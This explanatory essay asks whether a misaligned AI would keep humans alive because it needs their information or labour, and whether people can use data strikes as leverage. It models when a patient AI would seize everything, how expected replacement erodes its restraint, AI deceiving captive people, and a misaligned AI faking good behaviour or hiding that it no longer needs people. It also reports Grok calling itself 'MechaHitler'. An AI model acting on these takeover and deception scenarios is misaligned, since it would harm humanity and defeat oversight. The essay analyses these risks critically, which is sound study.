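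Musk restated the idea in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. He said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. He argued that killing everyone would give it only slightly more robots or solar cells, and it would lose "the information associated with humanity". He said that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have created protected zones for them instead. Musk described all this as probable at best, and he doesn't expect people to stay in control of vastly more intelligent AI systems.

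### Would it be curious about people?

Almost any goal gives an AI some use for information, but not necessarily for information about people. An AI that makes paperclips has to understand metal. It would also have reasons to study people while they could buy its paperclips or switch it off, but those reasons would disappear once people were gone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and they doubt that it would be curious in the human sense. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they note that a chess program wins without feeling any drive to win. They expect a superintelligence to learn about the world and test hypotheses without being fascinated by anything.

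Musk plans to make curiosity the AI's aim. Scott Alexander replies in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that nobody knows how to do this reliably. Developers reward behaviour, and many motives can produce the same behaviour. An AI rewarded for uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons might learn to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to get if the solar system were empty. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, since its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop.

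In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a real example of imprecise control. xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". This was a failure of written instructions, so it is weaker evidence about what better training might achieve.

Even a truly curious AI might prefer subjects other than people. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* objected that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible might use people's atoms to build computers for that. The essay's author replied that a superintelligence would prefer more complex subjects. Pi is simple in Kolmogorov's sense, because a short program can print its digits. But random noise is as complex as data can be, because no program shorter than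 the noise itself can reproduce it. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* warns that an AI that valued this kind of complexity might eventually replace people with noise.

### Could anything else supply the information?

AI systems can already learn some things from proof checkers and laboratory instruments without asking people. The information they can get only from people is mostly about people themselves, such as what they want or how they will vote. An AI needs this information to serve people, manipulate them or defend itself against them. If it killed everyone, it would lose the information but also most of its reasons for wanting it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about Musk's plan in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026). If an AI wants to know where humanity will go, extinction is the easiest outcome for it to understand.

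The argument therefore works only if an AI would have some use for human information even without people around. One suggestion is that it might meet aliens or AI systems they built, and that human history would help it predict what they were like. This could apply even to an AI that only wanted to make things out of gold. But the AI could also study its own history, other animals or new forms of life that it made for the purpose, and it would learn less from each additional year of studying people.

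Musk rejects such substitutes because he thinks extra robots would all be the same. Patel suggested that an AI could make a million different varieties, and Mowshowitz likewise asks why it wouldn't make its AI systems different from one another. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that a superintelligence could design minds far more diverse than people and much cheaper to run. Musk's view has some support, because groups of current models tend to repeat themselves even when researchers mix models from different companies. But a superintelligence may not share this limit, so it would be risky to rely on it.

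Simulated people are another possible substitute. In the discussion of *AI Needs Us?*, one commenter accepted that an AI would need some real people while it adjusted its simulations to behave as people do, but argued that it wouldn't need them once the simulations were accurate enough. The author doubted that simulations could become that accurate, because people are too complex. The commenter added that even a working simulation would need to be checked against real people.

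How much verification the AI needs depends on what it wants to know. If it wants to know what societies like ours tend to do, it could run many simulations and compare them with recorded history. None would have to match our own future exactly. But if it cared about what these particular people will do next, no simulation could replace them, for the reasons *AI Needs Us?* gives. Musk's curious AI would need this second, rather specific interest.

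Records would be enough for many other purposes. AI companies have already copied much of the archive, and killing the people who wrote it wouldn't erase it. A more capable AI could also scan people's brains before killing them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that keeps human brains "in amber", or stores a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged. In their most hopeful scenario, aliens buy a copy of the file and run digital versions of the people in it. An AI could therefore preserve information about humanity without sparing anyone.

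### What a patient ruler would spare

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, makes a more rigorous case for restraint, although his model is about goods rather than information. In the model, the AI's goal is to get paperclips. It gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc that people own. At first, people can punish the AI for theft. If punishing a theft would leave them better off than tolerating it, the AI expects to be punished and buys the zinc instead.

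Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. People may still be able to move to a rival AI's territory, so an AI that doesn't want to lose its zinc producers has to let them keep something. In the next case, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. It can still choose between taking everything at once and what Thompson calls taxing, which is taking a moderate share each year.

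People who lose everything have little reason to produce more. Taking everything therefore gives the AI a large amount *S* in the first year but only a small amount *s* in each later year, while taxing gives it *T* every year. The AI's discount factor, *δ*, is the value it puts today on one unit next year. If *δ* is 0.99, a supply of 1 unit a year, starting now, is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

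units today. In general, taxing is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*) and taking everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI does at least as well by taxing when

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose that taking everything people have brings an AI 50 units now and 0.2 a year afterwards, while taxing them brings 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.99, taxing is worth 100 and taking everything is worth about 70. With a factor of 0.95, taxing is worth 20 and taking everything about 54. Taxing is therefore the better choice only if the AI is patient enough. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting claim on a country's output has an interest in keeping the country productive. A patient AI might even accept limits on its own power, such as a fixed tax rate, so that people felt safe enough to produce more.

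In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it gains nothing from leaving people productive. But it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, and people can choose to produce just enough to live on unless the AI pays in advance for more. Let *E* be what the AI gains from buying zinc, *I* what it gains by ignoring people, and *β* its discount factor between payment and delivery. The AI pays in advance if *βE* ≥ *I*. If buying is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 8, *β* has to be at least 0.8.

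Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. That may be true of an AI that has already taken control, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it has less reason to be patient, because it may not be there to receive later benefits. If it had a 50% chance of being replaced each year, a discount factor of 0.99 would effectively fall to about 0.5. A supply of 1 unit a year would then be worth only about 2 units today, so taking everything would look much more attractive.

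### Why information isn't like zinc

The point about future output also applies to information, since an AI could not steal the slang of 2040 in 2030, or an election result before anyone had voted. But it could try to predict them. Unlike a forecast of zinc, which is useless for making paperclips, a good forecast of an election may be almost as useful as the result.

Information also lasts. A paperclip maker uses up its zinc and needs more the next year, but an AI that has learned how people bargain can keep using that knowledge, so each year of watching people would probably teach it less than the last. The table shows how much this matters with a discount factor of 0.99.

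| What people supply | Value today |
|---|---|
| 1 unit a year forever | 100 |
| 1 unit at first, falling by 1% a year | 50 |
| 1 unit a year until a free substitute appears after 50 years | 39 |
| 1 unit a year until a free substitute appears after 10 years | 10 |
| 1 unit at first, falling by 10% a year | 9 |

The model's main restraint on the AI is that people produce less when it takes too much. This works less well for information, because an AI can copy someone's diary without leaving the writer with any less. People could stop mining zinc or refuse to answer an AI's questions, but they can't stop having opinions and habits for it to observe. Rivalry between AI systems would also protect people less, because an AI that has recorded something can sell copies to the others.

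How much an AI would lose by keeping people around depends on its situation. Musk is right that humanity uses a tiny share of the solar system. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread into space could leave Earth alone and lose little. But an AI still confined to Earth would compete with people for land and electricity. It would also risk people switching it off or building a rival.

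### When a cheaper substitute appears

Thompson uses comparative advantage to answer the objection that a superintelligence could make its own zinc. Even if it were better than people at everything, its computing power might be more valuable for designing nanomachines, so it would still gain by leaving the zinc to people.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, point out that the argument from comparative advantage assumes the AI can't get rid of people and trade with something better. They cite the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark wrote that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that this wage no longer paid for its feed. Although comparative advantage guarantees that people have something to offer, the AI may value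 the land they live on more.

This changes the effect of patience, which protects people in Thompson's model but here would give the AI a reason to invest in replacing them. Suppose that people supply information worth 1 unit a year and use land and energy from which the AI could otherwise gain 0.6. If machines could supply the same information using resources worth 0.1 a year, the AI would gain 0.5 a year by replacing people. With a discount factor of 0.99, that gain is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 units today, so the AI would spend up to 50 units developing the machines. A more patient AI, with a factor of 0.999, would spend up to 500.

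Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't rely on human inputs. He argues that it would have little reason to steal, and that people might bribe it to reduce side effects such as pollution. But a bribe works only if the AI wants something from people, so it is unclear what they could offer this one. It might also have a reason to steal, because it could want the land people live on even if it needed nothing they produce.

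An AI's need for people's labour might protect them for longer than its need for their information. One estimate in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is that getting from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion good, cheap robots would take 10 to 20 years. An AI could spend those years recording and studying people, so by the time it no longer needed their labour, it might not need their information either.

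### Alive, but in what conditions?

A lasting need for human information wouldn't necessarily protect everyone. A random sample of 1,000 people can represent the opinions of a billion quite accurately, so an AI that only wanted to know what people think could keep very few of them. Musk's version, in which the AI wants to watch a civilisation develop, would protect more people because the AI would have to keep something like a civilisation.

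If an AI kept a few humans, they might not live well. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would happen if an AI valued symmetry and somehow found people very symmetrical. It could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using as few resources as possible. Farmers have treated chickens in much this way, breeding them to lay faster or grow more meat and keeping them in terrible conditions because that was the cheapest way to get eggs. The pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens, not from demand for eggs. Musk's chimpanzee reserves probably also depend on people who care about chimpanzees. Even animal farming may not last, since companies are trying to make beef without cows.

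An AI that kept people in captivity might learn little from them about how free people live. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) relies on this limitation. It proposes giving AI systems a belief called Simulation Theology, according to which the world is a training run and human lives are its data. Killing people would remove data, and farming them would make the data too uniform. Even a benevolent AI that arranged varied lives for people would spoil the run by replacing their choices with its own. An AI that held this belief would expect to risk correction or termination if it did any of these things.

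The proposal avoids most of the objections by including the missing premises in the belief, even the premise that an AI can't take humanity's place. But it would work only while the AI held the belief. An AI capable of threatening humanity might also be able to recognize, especially if it had read the proposal, that its developers had invented the belief to protect themselves.

Even if an AI needed people to behave naturally, it could still deceive them. In the discussion of *AI Needs Us?*, one commenter imagined thousands of planets where real people live under a false sky, as in the film *The Truman Show*. They would make their own choices and produce realistic data without knowing that an AI controlled their world. If the AI wanted to study how civilisations survive wars and plagues, it would have a reason to let them happen.

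Scientists also learn a great deal from experiments that their subjects wouldn't choose. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments.

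Thompson accepts that his model allows slavery. He expects a patient owner to provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what people produced, and to avoid torture if it reduced their output. That would be much better than extinction, but it would protect people only from treatment that left the AI worse off. An AI that learned just as much from healthy, educated people who couldn't leave would have no reason to let them go.

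## Could people use the dependence as leverage, and what happens if it fades?

Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need. Train drivers can win higher pay because the trains stop when they strike. Writers, programmers and users supply AI companies with text, ratings and corrections, so they might win concessions in the same way. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to try. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. They can also poison it, for instance by playing songs they hate so that a music service learns the wrong tastes, or give it to a competitor.

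### How much a strike can hurt

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommendation system in *Data Strikes*, using a million ratings from 6,040 people. The system's score was the share of the films each user liked that it ranked near the top of that user's list. With everyone's data it scored 77.4%, while ranking films by their average rating scored 1.4 points less. When a random 30% of users went on strike, the system's score fell by 0.7 points, so the strike removed about half the benefit of personalisation.

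Much of this damage fell on the strikers themselves, who now got generic recommendations. Non-strikers lost about 25% of the benefit of personalisation. In a dataset with 20 times as many ratings, non-strikers lost only about 4% when 30% of users went on strike, and 77% of users had to strike to cause the same loss as in the smaller dataset.

A boycott, in which people stop using the service altogether, did far more damage. When 30% of users left, the score fell to 53.9%. It would have fallen to 54.2% (0.7 × 77.4) even if the recommendations had stayed as good, so nearly all of the loss came from losing customers rather than their data.

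Language models learn from far more data than this, and the scaling law for pretraining gives a rough idea of what a strike would do to them. If people withdraw a random fraction *f* of the text, the part of the loss due to limited text, *B*/*U*^β, grows by a factor of

(1 − *f*)^−β.

If the scaling exponent β is 0.3, losing 10% of the training text raises the part of a model's error that depends on the amount of data by about 3%, losing half raises it by 23%, and losing 90% doubles it. One person in ten million withholding their text makes no measurable difference, so a strike would need an enormous number of participants to reduce a model's general ability.

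Giving data to a competitor works better for small groups. Suppose the withdrawn 10% goes to a rival with a tenth as much text. This doubles the rival's dataset and reduces the same part of its loss by 19%. But the rival may still lack the money or computing power to compete.

Small groups can also do more damage by withdrawing data on one subject. In the film experiment, when half of the women went on strike, the remaining women lost about four times as much as everyone else. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, a 2026 blog post, applies this to frontier models. As companies sell models for more specialised work, there are more cases where only about ten people can produce or check the relevant data. Those ten could bargain effectively, at least until the company found a substitute.

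### Blocking, charging and suing

Most real attempts to withhold data have come from websites. A site can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers (programs that copy web pages) it wants to keep out. By September 2025, more than 3.8 million web domains were refusing AI training this way through a service from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites (Cloudflare, 2025). *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and *Time* go further by blocking all AI crawlers except those they have approved.

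Publishers have had more trouble refusing Google, because its crawler collects pages for both search and AI training, and each site needs visitors from Google more than Google needs that site's pages. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that, from September, sites that blocked training would also block crawlers that serve both purposes. It then added a less strict option, which lets these crawlers in for search and asks their owners not to train on the pages. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training but under 1% block search.

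In October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to respect one shared opt-out signal. *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (Owen, 2026) reports that only Anthropic was already doing so. OpenAI said it would follow within months, and Google and Microsoft in 2027. The signal covers how companies use a page but doesn't stop them from copying it, so publishers have to trust them to keep the promise. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) explains that at Google the signal will also cover "grounding", in which Gemini models use web pages to answer questions. Opting out of grounding could matter more than opting out of training, because models depend on search for recent news.

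Other publishers would rather be paid. Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business both sell tools for charging crawlers, but a site that charges may disappear from AI answers (Manic, 2026, *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You*). Some publishers have added terms to their websites that allow copying only for search. They plan to bill AI companies for any other copying and sue any that don't pay (Ponsford, 2026, *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*).

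The biggest payment so far came from a lawsuit. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train models on books it had bought, but that it had no right to build a library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. Authors won this money through copyright law, as payment for past copying, without having withheld anything.

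In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusals have made models worse. They took a web dataset and removed every page whose owner had opted out by January 2025, which cut the dataset by 8%. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the full and reduced versions.

| Training data | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 |
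| Without sites that had opted out | 42.8 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 |

The refusals had no visible effect on general knowledge, but they made the models somewhat worse at spotting deliberately altered facts and at answering questions based on tables and lists. In a second experiment, medical pages from sites that had opted out improved the models' medical knowledge. One reason for the small effect is that other sites republish articles. Passages matching *New York Times* articles appeared in 0.35% of documents before the filtering and 0.27% afterwards.

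These models were too weak to settle the matter. They scored 32% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%, so they may not have been able to use the missing pages. The experiment also didn't test what would happen if newspapers stopped reporting.

### Why refusing is hard

Developers already have copies of most of the archive, so a strike can withhold only what people produce next. Deleting an old post doesn't remove what a model learned from it. *Apertus*, an open model from Swiss universities, is a rare exception because its developers voluntarily applied websites' current refusals to pages collected years earlier (*Apertus*, 2025). A regulator can force a company to go further. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the face recognition models it had trained on them.

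A single willing supplier can also defeat a boycott. Suppose ten news sites report the same council vote and an AI company would pay £1,000 to learn the result. If nine refuse to sell, the tenth can still supply it. If all ten are willing, they will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of making a copy, which is almost nothing. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) conclude in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that people who produce information have to bargain together. They want organisations to negotiate on behalf of journalists, researchers and ordinary users, and governments to confirm that this doesn't break competition law. Even then, nobody owns the result of the vote, so an outsider could read one article and sell a summary.

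All of this gives people leverage over companies, which have to worry about customers, reputations and court cases. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT, which claimed 1.5 million participants, urged people to leave ChatGPT after a dispute over AI companies' dealings with the American government. Many people seem to have moved to Claude. That may have put pressure on OpenAI, but it gave Anthropic more users and data, and it gave people no direct power over either company's models. Cancelling subscriptions wouldn't give people leverage over a misaligned AI that had escaped its developer's control, though refusing to maintain its power supply might.

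### When institutions stop needing people

People may lose leverage even if no AI system ever turns against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because they can't run without people. People influence them visibly by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly because employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them. If AI systems can do all of this better or more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to replace people, and those that refuse will lose out.

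A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Governments that get most of their money from oil have less reason to, and political scientists have long argued that this makes them less answerable to their people. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have the same effect. Replacing police and soldiers with machines would also remove an older protection, since people can refuse to fire on a crowd.

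They argue that cultural ideas have so far needed living people to carry them. Useful practices such as recipes spread partly because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful ideas spread too, but those that did too much damage tended to disappear along with the communities that held them. Ideas that AI systems could write, choose and pass on to one another wouldn't have this limit. They could spread because machines reproduce them easily, even if they were bad for everyone who came across them.

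They give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This shows a pattern passing from one model to others through the web. But people spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, so it isn't yet an example of culture that doesn't need people.

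In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture might flourish but still lose its influence. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little say in how the surrounding states govern. In the worst outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even as the economy grows.

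### Do rights depend on usefulness?

An obvious objection is that many people already have rights and incomes without being useful to anyone powerful. Pensioners don't work, yet they vote, own property and receive money from the state. People could likewise own shares in AI companies, or vote to tax those companies and distribute the revenue. Norway became rich from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries.

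Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution could keep people comfortable, at least for a while. But they worry that redistribution would make everyone dependent on the state when the state no longer depends on them. A government that pays all its citizens' living costs can threaten to stop. If a government threatened pensioners this way today, their working relatives would object, and so would officials and judges, who will be old one day themselves. If AI systems did the governing and policing, fewer people would be able to object effectively.

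This reply shows that votes and property would become less secure, but not that they would fail. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them since, which suggests that a country can keep such institutions when its government relies less on taxpayers. But Norway still had Norwegian workers, officials and soldiers, so it doesn't test the extreme case. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out as another weakness that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. Millions of people who had lost their jobs but could still vote might well interrupt it.

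People could be safer in one respect if AI no longer needed them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a very advanced AI would have no use for humanity and therefore no reason to exploit it as people exploit factory-farmed animals. The author thinks such an AI would probably keep people alive and well if it cared about them even slightly, because doing so would require so little, though they would get only a tiny share of the universe's resources. A commenter replied that this balance is very fragile, since an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out.

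### Good behaviour while the need lasts

A misaligned AI that still needs people has a good reason to cooperate with them, as the patient AI does in Thompson's model. The cooperation might end when the need does, and it could end sooner. Suppose an AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.99 could gain 50 units by seizing everything people have. Waiting a year reduces the value of that gain by half a unit. If people supply the AI with something worth 1 unit a year, it does better to wait. Once partial substitutes have cut the value of what people supply to 0.4 units a year, it does better to seize everything now, even though it still has some use for people.

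This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Imagine that people give a 10% chance that an AI is misaligned. If it needs them, it might have a 98% chance of behaving well for a year even if it is misaligned, compared with 99% if it isn't. After a good year, the chance that it is misaligned is

(0.1 × 0.98) ÷ (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.9%,

so people have learned almost nothing. If a misaligned AI with no need for people would behave well only half the time, a good year without that need would bring the figure down to about 5%. But it would be reckless to make an AI independent in order to find out. Developers can simulate independence instead, though an AI that recognises the simulation may go on behaving well.

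An AI's promises have the same problem. It could sincerely agree to protect people in exchange for their help but have no reason to keep the agreement once it could manage without them. People would do better to ask for things that are hard to take back, such as the ability to inspect its work or shut it down, and to ask while they still have something to offer. The same applies to citizens and workers who want shares in AI companies or stronger legal rights.

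### Signs that the need is fading

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy AI systems account for, how much money they spend without supervision, and how much popular content they make. Measures of human data would also help. Each sign in the table could have another explanation.

| Sign | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| AI companies let data licences and expert contracts lapse, and their models keep improving | The work has become too hard for the experts to check |
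| Models trained without new human text do as well on recent subjects as models trained with it | Copies or summaries of human text got into the training data |
| Automated labs run for months without staff | People still supply the parts and chemicals |
| Governments get more from taxing AI companies than from taxing wages | The companies' profits still come from human customers |
| AI systems make most of the popular songs and articles | People still decide what becomes popular |

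Several of these changes together would be harder to explain away than any one alone. Seeing none of them would offer limited reassurance, because a misaligned AI that knew people were watching for them could keep asking for human data long after it stopped needing any.
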